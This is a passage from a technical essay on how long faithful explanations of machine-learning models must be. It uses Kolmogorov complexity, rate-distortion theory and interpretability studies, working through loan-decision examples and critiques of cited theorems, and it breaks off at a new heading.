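The proof builds a program for y from two parts, the explanation and a code word. Someone with the explanation can calculate the probability of every answer and then design a code that gives likely answers short code words, like the code for the weather reports. In this code, the code word for y is about log₂(1/Q(y|x)) bits long. The explanation and the code word together are enough to reproduce y from x, so their total length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that does so. The extra logarithm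 accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends, and c accounts for the interpreter and the decoder.

Suzuki and Wang show that the complexity of the correct probabilities, which might seem a more natural measure, doesn't determine how long an exact explanation of a good model must be. For example, the correct probabilities for a task could follow a simple rule, except that one extremely complicated sentence is very slightly more likely than the rule implies. An exact description of those probabilities has to include the sentence, so it can be arbitrarily long. A model that ignores the exception still performs almost perfectly and has a short, completely faithful explanation.

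### What the inequality requires for one page

The shortest program that outputs an answer is never much longer than the answer, because a program can contain the answer and print it. The inequality therefore never requires the explanation of a single answer to be much longer than the answer.

Suppose a model's answer fills a page of 3,000 characters, or 21,000 bits at seven bits per character. The table gives the minimum length of a completely faithful explanation in three cases, ignoring the constant c. The figures for the English pages use an assumed length of two bits per character for the shortest program. In the last case, the model could have given many other answers, and this one has a log-perplexity of one bit per character.

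| One-page answer | C(y\|x), bits | Log-perplexity, bits | Minimum explanation, characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random characters, always the same | 21,000 | 0 | 2,996 |
| English, always the same | 6,000 | 0 | 854 |
| English, one of many possible answers | 6,000 | 3,000 | 426 |

Even the longest of these explanations fits on a page. As a benchmark for human memory, Suzuki and Wang use the world record for reciting π, 70,000 digits, which is at most 233,000 bits, or eleven times as much as the page of random characters. For a one-word answer, such as "rejected", the inequality requires no more than about eight characters.

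When the model's answer never varies, "The model gives the following answer to this question", followed by the answer, is always an exact explanation. It is useless, since the reader has already seen the answer. For the page of random characters, it is close to the minimum length. For the English page, it is more than three times the minimum, but only slightly longer than the answer, and anyone who can read the answer can read the explanation. If the answer is also complex and correct, all four conditions appear to hold. So for single answers, the impossibility depends on "short" meaning shorter than the answer.

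The constant c weakens the requirement further. In the proof, c includes three times the length of the interpreter, though a more careful calculation would reduce this to little more than the interpreter's length. The interpreter would probably have to be a language model itself to turn explanations in ordinary English into exact probabilities. Even a one-megabyte interpreter would be 8 million bits long, so the inequality would require nothing for a one-page answer.

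Suzuki and Wang consider a different objection, that log-perplexity might be about as large as the complexity of the answer, which would leave nothing for the explanation to make up. They reply that this isn't true in general, and give the example of a task whose only correct output is a long string that no short program can produce. A perfect model always gives that string, so its log-perplexity is zero, but an exact explanation has to contain the whole string.

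The example also shows why the inequality needs Kolmogorov complexity. The output is certain, so the task's entropy is zero. If entropy replaced C(y|x) in the averaged inequality, the log-perplexity alone would always satisfy it, however short the explanation was. But reciting a fixed random string is unlike most things people want from AI. The closest everyday equivalent is answering a question with a long factual answer, such as a list of 200 boiling points. An exact explanation of the model's answer has to include the boiling points, which a reader could look up instead.

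### Many answers at once

Suzuki and Wang point out that a global explanation must be at least about as long as the longest explanation needed for any one input, because anyone who has it can work out the model's behaviour on that input. If none of the model's answers is longer than a page, this minimum is only about a page.

The same two-part proof gives a much higher minimum when an explanation must cover many answers together. Suppose a model answers each of a million questions with a different page of random characters, always the same one for a given question, and no page helps to predict another. A global explanation must contain enough to reproduce all the pages, so it needs about 21 billion bits, or 2.6 gigabytes. Reading a million pages would take about half a working life. However many questions are added, the minimum can't exceed the length of the model's shortest program, because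 that program is an exact global explanation. At that length, the inequality gives the same limit as Rao's theorem.

*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also considers many inputs together. The behaviour to explain is a finite record of inputs and outputs. An explanation is verifiable if people can run it on inputs and check the results without access to the original model. The paper proves that anyone can turn an exact, verifiable explanation into a program that reproduces the record, so apart from constant overheads, the explanation can't be much smaller than the shortest program that does so.

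This resembles Rao's theorem, but the paper is stricter because it counts everything a person needs to apply and check an explanation as part of that explanation. Suppose a researcher draws a diagram of a language model in which one box stands for a pattern of internal activity that means "legal text". To use the diagram on a new document, a reader needs something that detects the pattern, which might be the first half of the model. Similarly, a collection of local rules needs a selector to determine which rule applies to each input.

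A correction can also be longer than the rule it corrects. Suppose the 128-bit rule gets 100 of the bank's 10,000 recorded decisions wrong, in no particular pattern. Specifying which 100 takes about 800 bits, so the full explanation is more than seven times as long as the rule. If all the errors instead involve incomes ending in 4417, the correction takes only the 23 extra characters in the longer test, or 184 bits. This is why the paper concludes that local and approximate explanations save space only if the selector or the set of disagreements is simple.

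The paper found large gaps between the visible explanation and the full package in experiments on a variety of models. It recommends that researchers report "the whole ledger", which is a fair standard for an explanation meant to replace a model. But an applicant rejected by a bank doesn't need to replace the bank's network, and an auditor who can run the model may need a description of only the part under investigation.

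### Exact explanations of small networks

Researchers can already produce exact explanations of part of a small network's behaviour. A logical explanation is a formula with a guarantee that the network puts every input satisfying it in the same class. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a network that has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons. The network puts the input (1, 1, 3) in the first of two classes. One logical explanation is x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃, because any input that meets this condition switches off the second neuron, and the network then puts the input in the first class. The condition covers only part of that class, but a little algebra gives 4x₂ ≤ 6x₁ + 5x₃ as the rule for all of it.

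Explanations of larger networks can be much longer. Kolárik and colleagues trained networks with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons to classify images with up to 3,072 input values. Some of their formulas took up tens or hundreds of megabytes each. VeriX, an earlier tool, produced explanations of a few kilobytes, but it considers each input value separately and can't express a relation such as x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃. Its explanations also covered fewer cases. For images of handwritten digits, VeriX could guarantee the classification only when a few isolated pixels changed, while the longer formulas allowed many more to change.

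The longest formulas are much bigger than the networks they explain. A network that sorts images into 43 kinds of traffic sign, with 14 layers of 50 neurons, has about 189,000 parameters, which take up 0.76 megabytes at 32 bits each. A 100-megabyte formula is about 130 times that size and describes only some of the inputs in one class.

These sizes can't be the minimum, because "the network puts this input in the class for stop signs" meets the definition of a logical explanation, and writing out the network in full would take less than a megabyte. The method derives its formulas from automated proofs, and simplifying them is a separate job. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) improved the VeriX method in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, making its explanations of traffic-sign classifications 38% smaller. They also found that the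 size of an explanation helps to detect misclassified images and images unlike those in the training data.

Kolárik and colleagues say that the size of their formulas doesn't stop people from interpreting them. Within seconds, a computer can use a formula to draw a picture of how much darker a digit's pixels could become without changing the classification. This is useful, but the picture shows just one of the many images the formula covers, so the person sees an example rather than the exact explanation.

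The length of an exact explanation also depends on its form. Suppose a lender asks 100 yes-or-no questions and approves anyone who answers yes to the first and to at least 30 of the others. That one-sentence rule is an exact global explanation. But many methods explain a decision by listing answers that guarantee it. For an applicant who said yes to the first question and to exactly 30 others, the list needs all 31 answers, since changing any of them to no would lead to rejection. If people who said yes to the first question answered the rest at random, that first answer alone would correctly predict approval for more than 99.99% of them.

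Exact explanations are often much longer than nearly exact ones, according to *Provably efficient succinct and precise explanations*. For models in general, no known efficient method reliably finds an exact explanation even close to the shortest possible length. According to the 2024 survey *Logic-Based Explainability*, exact explanations can be far too large for a human decision-maker to understand, so researchers have developed versions that hold with high probability.

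### Lengths that nobody can compute

These theorems are hard to apply because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general. Anyone can prove that a model has a short exact explanation by producing one, but proving that it has none is harder. Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any given set of axioms can prove lower limits on complexity only up to some fixed number of bits. So even if a particular language model has no exact explanation shorter than a gigabyte, mathematicians could not prove it from their usual axioms.

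Suzuki and Wang accept that nobody is likely to compute their measure of a task's complexity. They hypothesize that real tasks are complex, citing the fact that nobody could generate good text before large language models. This is reasonable evidence that a short program for the job is hard to find, but weaker evidence that none exists, because the bank's staff did not know that a one-line rule would reproduce their network.

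The measure also depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-character command for running Kimi-K3.1-Pro, that model would have a complexity of eight bits. Complexities measured in two languages can differ by at most roughly the length of a program that translates between them, which might be a few megabytes for ordinary languages. That difference hardly matters for a model whose shortest program takes terabytes, but it would far exceed any limit on a one-page explanation.

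A short program may also be impossible for a person to follow. *Explanation* (2023) defines an explanation as a program and its input that together are shorter than the statement they explain. By this definition, a forecasting program and its sensor readings can explain a weather forecast, although nobody could trace the calculation. The paper suggests that speed should count as well as length. Requiring an explanation to run quickly can lengthen the shortest one but never shorten it, so the shortest explanation that people could work through may be far longer than these theorems imply. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on running time to future work.

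If people can understand only short explanations, proving that no short one exists is enough to prove that no understandable one exists, even if many short programs are unreadable. The assumption that an explanation has to be short is more doubtful. Suzuki and Wang consider explanations that are long but repetitive, such as "01" written a million times, and reply that these always have a short equivalent. A dictionary is harder to dismiss, because it is long and no short program could produce it, yet anyone who knows the alphabet can find a word in it without reading it from beginning to end.

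## How much accuracy a shorter explanation must give up

People can often make an explanation much shorter if they tolerate some errors. Sound compression similarly reduces file size by giving up some accuracy. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* notes that this compression removes very high and very low frequencies because listeners can't hear them.

### The length–error curve

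For a given model and error measure, ε(k) is the lowest error that an explanation of at most k bits can achieve. The length–error curve plots ε(k) against k. It never rises, because any explanation that fits within 100 bits also fits within 200, and it reaches zero at the length of the shortest exact explanation.

The bank's original loan network, without the 4417 trick, gives three points. It rejects half of all applicants, so someone with no explanation who always guesses "rejected" is wrong 50% of the time. The test `income<3e4`, which takes 80 bits, is wrong 10% of the time, and the 128-bit rule is never wrong. The curve passes through these points or below them, since a more accurate explanation of the same length might exist.

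Rao uses the curve to test whether regulations are feasible. If a regulator demands an explanation of at most k bits with an error of at most δ, developers can comply only if that combination lies on or above the curve for their model. A rule for a whole industry has to be feasible for every model in it. This test is more useful than Rao's claim that capability, comprehensibility and accuracy conflict, because it requires the regulator to specify k and δ.

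### A function with no pattern

Consider a function that takes 20 binary digits and answers yes or no. It has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a table of its answers takes 1,048,576 bits. Suppose someone filled in the table by tossing a coin for each input. A counting argument shows how accurate an explanation of 8,000 bits, or 1,000 characters, could be:

1. Fewer than 2^8,001 explanations have at most 8,000 bits, and each describes one table.
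2. Let D be the share of answers that may be wrong, up to a half. At most 2^(1,048,576 · h(D)) tables are that close to any given table, where h(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D.
3. All the explanations together therefore cover at most about 2^(8,000 + 1,048,576 · h(D)) tables, out of 2^1,048,576.
4. To cover a typical table, D has to be large enough that 1 − h(D) = 8,000/1,048,576, or about 0.0076. This gives D ≈ 0.449.

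So the best explanation of this length is wrong about 45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same formula gives the length needed for other error rates.

| Error allowed | Minimum length, bits | Share of the full table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 44.9% | 8,000 | 0.8% |
| 40% | 30,000 | 2.9% |
| 25% | 198,000 | 19% |
| 10% | 557,000 | 53% |
| 1% | 964,000 | 92% |
| 0% | 1,048,576 | 100% |

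*Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data* proves that these lengths are also sufficient, apart from a small correction. For each D, there is a list of about 2^(1,048,576 · (1 − h(D))) tables such that every possible table is within D of at least one on the list. The explanation only has to give that table's position on the list. This works for any yes/no function of 20 digits, so no such function has a much worse curve than the random one.

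Nobody could write out a list that long, but a simpler method comes fairly close. It divides the inputs into 8,000 groups of about 131 and states the more common answer in each group, which gives an error of about 46.5%. Listing the correct answers to 8,000 inputs and guessing the rest is much worse, with an error of 49.6%.

Rao also has a theorem about random functions. Its proof supports the conclusion that any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The theorem extends this limit to any explanation that is not almost as long as the table, which is too strong. An explanation that lists three quarters of the table and leaves the reader to guess the rest takes 786,432 bits and is wrong only about 12.5% of the time.

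### Curves of other shapes

A function that follows a 100-bit rule can be explained perfectly in 100 bits, even though its full table is as long as that of any other function of the same inputs. The accuracy of a shorter explanation depends on the rule. Suppose the answer is yes when the number of 1s among the 20 digits is odd. Anyone who looks at only 19 of the digits is wrong half the time, because the unseen digit can always reverse the answer. If the answer is instead yes when more than half the digits are 1s, someone who looks at just the first digit is right 59% of the time.

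Shannon's rate–distortion function is always convex, as *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains, so each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the one before. Rao argues that explanations of smooth models have the same diminishing returns, but proves this only beyond some unspecified length, at which the error may already be zero.

As explanations of a single function get longer, the least possible error can stay flat for long stretches and then drop suddenly. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data* gives an example in which, for a table of 1,048,576 bits, the least error would fall from a third to a sixth at around 86,000 bits. This could happen if the function followed a complicated 86,000-bit rule but a sixth of its answers, chosen at random, had been reversed. An explanation that included most of the rule would be little help, and one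 that reproduced every answer would need about 767,000 bits.

Trained models lie somewhere between the random function and the simple rule. Nobody can calculate the curve of a large model, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. De Rooij and Vitányi's *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* estimates curves for smaller objects with ordinary compression programs instead.

*Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data* describes an experiment on a picture of a cross with random noise added. An exact description of the noisy picture took about 3,100 bits. The error of the best approximation fell quickly over the first 250 bits and much more slowly after that. At 250 bits, the best approximation was the original clean cross with three wrong pixels, so the first 250 bits described the cross and the rest described the noise.

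A bend in a model's curve might likewise show where its general rule ends and its exceptions begin. But exceptions aren't always noise: the curve of the dishonest programmer's loan network is almost flat after the first 128 bits, and the remaining part is the 4417 trick.

### What counts as an error

Everything so far used the average error over some set of inputs. With worst-case error, an explanation of a yes/no function is either exact or as bad as possible. For the random function, an explanation of a million bits would then be no better than one of 8,000.

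An explanation's average accuracy depends on which inputs are included. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) accounts for this by defining an explanation as a simple model that closely matches the original on a stated region of inputs. For the dishonest network, the 40% rule is wrong about one in 10,000 heavily indebted applicants, or one in 20,000 applicants overall. If 1% of heavily indebted applicants learned the trick and used it, the rule would be wrong about one in 200 applicants overall, even though neither the network nor the explanation had changed.

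Some errors also matter more than others. Suppose the bank can choose between two short explanations of the dishonest network. The first gives the 40% threshold but omits the trick. The second mentions the trick but gives the threshold as 50%, so it is wrong about the 8% of applicants whose debts are between 40% and 50% of income. If all errors count equally, the first explanation has 1/1,600 the error rate of the second. If the bank counts an undetected fraud as 10,000 times as serious as an ordinary mistake, the first has a weighted error of 0.5 and the second has 0.08.

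The right weights depend on what the explanation is for, so they can't be determined by mathematics alone. An applicant who wants to know how much debt to pay off needs an accurate threshold, while an auditor looking for fraud would rather know about the trick. A legal requirement of "less than 1% error" therefore means little unless the law also specifies the inputs and how much weight to give each kind of mistake.

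### Smooth models and local explanations

Worst-case error is more informative when a model outputs a number, such as a credit score between 0 and 1, because an explanation can then be slightly wrong everywhere. Rao considers smooth models, in which moving the input by a distance s changes the output by at most L·s, for some constant L. Each model's input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1.

One way to explain such a model is to divide the space of inputs into a grid of cells and state one output for each cell. To keep every error below δ, each side of the grid needs about L√d/(2δ) divisions. If L is 1 and δ is 0.1, a model with one input needs 5 cells, one with three inputs needs 729, and one with ten needs about a trillion.

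Rao concludes that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the grid shows only that this length is enough. A model that outputs the average of its ten inputs is smooth, and one line explains it exactly. Rao also gives a lower limit on the error of a k-bit explanation, roughly L·2^(−k/d), and takes it as proof that the exponential growth is unavoidable. But for ten inputs, that limit would allow an error of 0.1 with about 33 bits.

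A different argument shows that the growth does occur for the hardest smooth models. The space of ten inputs can be divided into 5^10 cells, or about 9.8 million. A smooth model could give a score of 0.5 except near the centre of each cell, where the score either rises to 0.6 or dips to 0.4. Any explanation with errors below 0.1 would reveal which cells have rises and which have dips, so most models of this kind need an explanation of almost 9.8 million bits.

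Real inputs may fill only a small part of the space. Rao gives the example of inputs with 1,000 measurements each that lie close to a ten-dimensional surface. The exponent is then 10 instead of 1,000. Rao's count leaves out the description of the surface, which the reader would also need.

Local explanations can be much shorter. Within a distance δ/L of an applicant, a single number is accurate enough, such as "scores near this applicant are about 0.7". For a larger region, a program that returns each cell's output has to store as many outputs as there are cells. Rao claims that the length grows only with the logarithm of the region's size, because a short program can work out which cell an input falls into and return that cell's output, but this leaves out the length of the stored outputs. If Rao were right, a region large enough to include every input would give a short global explanation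 of any smooth model.

Many local explanations can cover the whole space, but together they are no shorter than a global explanation. With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, covering the space takes at least 3.9 billion regions of radius 0.1. The reader also has to know where each explanation applies. Identifying one of 3.9 billion regions takes about 32 bits, while giving a score to one decimal place takes only three or four. If the regions form a regular grid, the reader can find the right entry by its position, but the collection is then the same as the global explanation.

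### Mutual information and the length of an explanation

Rao also tries to derive a limit from the mutual information between a model's input X and its output. Call this I. According to Rao, if an explanation g has a Kolmogorov complexity K(g) that is smaller than I by more than a constant, its average error is at least about

2^(−(K(g) − I(X; g(X)))),

where I(X; g(X)) is the mutual information between the input and the output that the explanation predicts.

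The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is a counterexample to Rao's formula. If the input is 1,000 random bits, the output contains all of them, so I is 1,000. The program `return x` takes 64 bits and explains the function perfectly, but the formula implies an error of at least about 2^936. The proof wrongly assumes that a function's output can't contain more information than the function's program. Here the information comes from the input, which the reader already has.

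Mutual information can also understate how long an exact explanation must be. The output of the random yes/no function has at most 1 bit of mutual information with the input, but an exact explanation of the function takes about a million bits.

Another of Rao's theorems states that an explanation with an error of at most δ needs at least R(δ) bits, minus a constant, where R is the model's rate–distortion function. Shannon defined that function for a random source, and Rao specifies a distribution of inputs but not of models. The theorem could mean several things:

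- If the source always produces the same model, R is zero and the theorem is true but tells us nothing.
- If the source is the stream of the bank's decisions, the theorem is false. An exact record of a million decisions takes about a million bits, but the 128-bit rule reproduces them all for anyone who has the applications.
- If R is the length of the shortest description of this particular model with an error of at most δ, the theorem only restates the definition of the length–error curve.

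A useful limit of this kind requires a distribution over models, like the coin tosses that produced the random function. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data* proves that, given such a distribution and under certain conditions, Shannon's function is close to the average of the individual models' curves. The curve of any one model may differ greatly from this average.

### Compressing the input instead of the model

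Several explanation methods apply rate–distortion theory to a single decision, but most compress the input rather than the model. They search for a small part of the input that is enough to determine the output.

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, choose a set S of input values to keep and fill in the others at random. The distortion is half the average squared change in the model's output:

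D(S) = E[½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))²],

where Φ is the model, x is the original input and y is the input after the random filling. The "rate" is the number of values kept, not a number of bits. The best explanation is the smallest set that keeps the distortion below a chosen limit.

The rejected applicant has an income of $40,000 and debts of $18,000. If the explanation keeps both figures, the decision never changes and the distortion is zero. If it keeps only the debts, the network still rejects the applicant whenever the randomly drawn income is below $45,000. If this happens 70% of the time, the distortion is 0.15. Keeping nothing gives a distortion of 0.25, because half of all applicants are rejected. The shortest explanation with no distortion is therefore "income and debts", which omits both the years in the job and the 40% rule.

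An explanation of this kind can be short even when the model is complicated. If a network's decisions depended on income and debts through a table of a million random entries, "income and debts" would still be a complete answer. A simple model can also need a long explanation, as with the lender's 100 questions. For the rule about an odd number of 1s, the method has to keep all 20 digits.

The result also depends on how the method fills in the missing values. Many methods use zeros. An applicant with no income and no debts passes the 40% test, so the bank's network would approve an application filled in entirely with zeros, and the shortest explanation of any approval would contain no information. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in models that classify the points of a graph, such as people linked by friendships. Its method fills in the missing values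 at random and looks for explanations that remain valid whatever those values are. The paper also reports that one decision can have several adequate explanations with no parts in common.

Finding the smallest set is very hard. Macdonald and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for the class NP^PP. Computer scientists believe this class contains much harder problems than NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For this problem, even checking a proposed set is difficult, because it means counting how many of the possible fillings change the decision.

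Finding a set of inputs that is even close to the smallest is also hard. For a model with d inputs, no efficient method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1, unless P = NP. Keeping every input already guarantees a factor of d. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a model. If the puzzle has a solution, a small set of inputs explains the model's decision, and if it has none, every adequate set is far larger. An efficient method with such a guarantee could therefore be used to determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

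These results concern the worst case, and networks trained on real tasks may be easier. Macdonald and colleagues give each input a relevance score between 0 and 1 and gradually adjust the scores to reduce the sum of the distortion and a penalty on the total score. This did better than established methods on two sets of images, particularly when the explanation had to be small. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the approach to other kinds of model and applies it to audio and to physical simulations of cities.

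### The information bottleneck

A related group of methods measures both sides of the trade-off in mutual information. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) gives the standard form. From an input X, the method produces a compressed version Z that maximises

I(Z; Y) − β · I(X; Z),

where Y is the output and β sets the price of each bit kept from the input.

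With no restriction on Z, this formula has a useless solution. The bank's decision contains 1 bit, so an explanation that consists of the word "rejected" or "approved" scores 1 − β, the highest possible score when β is between 0 and 1. Designers of explanation methods avoid this by requiring Z to be a part of the input. For example, *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues) trains a selector to pick the features of each input that have the most mutual information with the model's output.

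Even then, a selector can encode the decision in its choice of feature. It could show years in the job for every rejected applicant and income for every approved one. Anyone who noticed the pattern could tell the decision from which feature was shown, even though years in the job have no effect on the decision.

Mutual information is also hard to calculate, so designers replace it with a simpler quantity. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses a mask that marks which points of a series to keep, and penalises the mask's expected size. In practice, this penalty is close to counting inputs, which is what the rate–distortion method does.

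The value of β can determine whether the explanation is right. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) tests a forecasting model with a built-in mask on artificial series, some of which contain a decoy. With β at 0.1, the mask's recall was between 0.76 and 0.79 on two tests, including the one with the decoy, while no other method scored above 0.62. With β at 0.02, its accuracy on the decoy test fell to between 0.09 and 0.36, where 0.5 is chance, which means the model was systematically selecting the decoy.

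The same mathematics has other uses. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) places the bottleneck on a layer of named concepts inside a model to reduce concept leakage, which is information that a concept carries beyond what its name describes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) applies rate–distortion theory to a network's internal activity. *Machine Learning Explainability from an Information-Theoretic Perspective* (Ganguly and Gupta, 2022) uses the same mathematics to choose between explanation methods. Its test, InfoExplain, needs only the input features, the model and the explanations, with no extra data from users.

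## Trade-offs measured inside neural networks

Nobody can calculate the length–error curve of a large trained network, but researchers can find points on or above it by writing an explanation and measuring its size and accuracy. The studies count size in different units, such as arithmetic steps, bits, connections or words, so their results can't be plotted on a single graph.

### Explanations turned into proofs

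In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of a small network into proofs about its accuracy. The network takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and is trained to output the largest. It is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 8,320 parameters and a single attention head, which sets how much weight each number gets. They trained 151 such networks from different random starting weights, and on average these gave the right answer for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

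The networks all work in much the same way. Increasing an input number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, and the network outputs the number with the most weight. For the input 12, 7, 40, 31, the 40 gets about 68,000 times as much weight as the 31. This explanation can fail when all four numbers are below about 7, but that happens for only about 0.01% of inputs.

To score an explanation like this, Gross and colleagues convert it into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some figure b:

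1. They write a program that calculates b from the network's weights.
2. They prove that, for any network of this design, b is never higher than the true accuracy.
3. They run the program on the trained network.
4. They count the arithmetic operations in the run and use the total as the length of the proof.

Without an explanation, the program has to try all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 140 trillion operations. An explanation shortens the proof by showing which calculations the program can skip. The program has to assume the worst case for anything it skips, so a wrong or vague explanation leads to a low b.

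One shortcut is to test only inputs with at most three different numbers. If the network gives the right answer for 12, 12, 40, 31 and 7, 7, 40, 31, and for a few similar inputs, it must also be right for 12, 7, 40, 31. A more drastic shortcut uses the finding that small numbers get very little weight. The program groups all sufficiently small numbers together and assumes that the input contains whichever of them would most push the network toward a wrong answer. The program can also replace the attention head's full table of weights with the strongest pattern in it.

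| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Small numbers grouped | 2.1 million | 70.2% | 8,200 |
| Small numbers grouped, attention simplified | 4.2 million | 67.5% | 4,100 |

The last column counts the free numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour fully after accepting the explanation. The explanation "Larger numbers get more weight, and the network outputs the one with the most" is a single sentence, but even the last proof in the table leaves about 4,100 numbers to fill in, roughly half the network's parameter count.

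Among proofs of similar length, b was higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, which supports using b to score faithfulness. But b also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The third proof in the table uses an algebraic trick that splits a quantity into its average and a remainder. Without the trick, the proved accuracy for the same network falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, and the program takes about as long. A low figure may therefore mean a weak proof rather than a wrong explanation.

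The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The attention head's table of weights is the product of several smaller tables. One pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that pattern causes a small error. It would be quicker to simplify each smaller table before multiplying them. Each simplification also causes a small error, but the proof has to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guarantees almost nothing.

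The same thing happens when someone adds up 1,000 errors of size 1. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 32, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 1,000. Checking every sign would fix this but make the proof long again. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer, which would be a serious problem for large models. They suggest settling for estimates of the typical error instead of worst-case guarantees.

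*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to score any explanation of a mechanism, because b reflects how accurate the explanation is and the proof's length reflects how simple it is. However, this length counts a computer's steps, so it doesn't measure how much a person has to read. The method also needs an exact definition of a right answer, which is easy to give for "output the largest number" but not for most of the tasks people give to language models.

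### Counting the bits in features

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, measure size in bits. They study activations, the numbers a network calculates internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these activations as a short list of features from a large dictionary, each with a strength. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

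Researchers have usually tried to make these lists as short as possible, in the hope that short lists are easier to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose minimising the description length instead. They imagine sending the activations to a friend who has the dictionary. If k of its D features are active and each strength takes B bits, the message for one token takes at most about

k · (B + log₂ D) bits,

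because it takes log₂ D bits to name one of D features.

For one layer of GPT-2, a published autoencoder has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on each token. Sending which features are active, along with their strengths at 7 bits each, takes 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 of the layer's activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one entry is ever active. This would take about 2,006 bits, but the paper gives 13,993 because the two terms in the formula were multiplied instead of added.

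The autoencoder still has the shortest message, though by a much smaller margin. It is also the only one of the three that loses information, since it captures 93% of the variation in the activations.

These figures leave out the dictionary, because it adds a negligible number of bits per token when the body of text is large enough. That is reasonable for a computer that processes billions of tokens, but a person would have to learn the dictionary first. At ten words per feature, the 25,000 descriptions for one layer of a 2019 model would take more than 17 hours to read. Each token's 1,405 bits would then take 70 seconds to read at 20 bits per second.

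Description length seems to favour more useful features than sparsity alone does. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of various sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error. Those with the fewest active features had learned something close to whole digits, while those with the most had learned small fragments. The shortest descriptions came from features that looked like pen strokes, which many digits share.

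An invented example shows how sparsity and description length can conflict. Suppose the features "French" and "legal text" are each active on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. Reporting them takes 0.938 bits per token, and an average of 0.20 features are active. Adding a third feature, "French legal text", that replaces the other two whenever both apply would lower the average to 0.19 active features but increase the description length to 0.954 bits. If nine-tenths of the French tokens were also legal text, the extra feature would improve both measures, reducing the description length to 0.598 bits.

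Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply the same principle to a network's parameters. They try to split the parameters into components that each carry out one mechanism, and they define the right split as the one that gives the shortest description of the network's behaviour per input. A network might need 100 components for everything it does but only three for a particular input, so the description for that input covers only those three. The description length is too hard to minimise directly, so the method minimises an approximation and estimates which components each input uses, which means its scores are not exact counts of bits.

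### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also train networks to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code with up to 999 in every 1,000 weights set to zero. They chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its loss, a penalty for poor predictions, at 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They measured the size of the explanation by counting the connections that remained.

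These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies this record to the end of the text. When the researchers removed only these circuits from the model, performance on the tasks fell sharply.

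The researchers used another circuit, which closes the brackets of a list, to predict a mistake. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging over all the tokens so far, so a very long list should dilute the average and make a nested list look flat. The complete model and dense models of similar ability did fail on long nested lists, which is good evidence that the explanation is right.

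However, the diagram of this circuit is much simpler than the parts it describes. The diagram has 7 nodes and 4 connections. The main components have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and components that the diagram omits have another 1,217. A researcher took about a day to interpret each circuit by hand, and Gao and colleagues chose the circuits that looked simplest.

Making a model larger eases the trade-off between small circuits and capability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

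*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of dense models. Even so, describing ten million weights in ten words each would take 100 million words, or about three and a half years of full-time reading.

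### Attribution graphs

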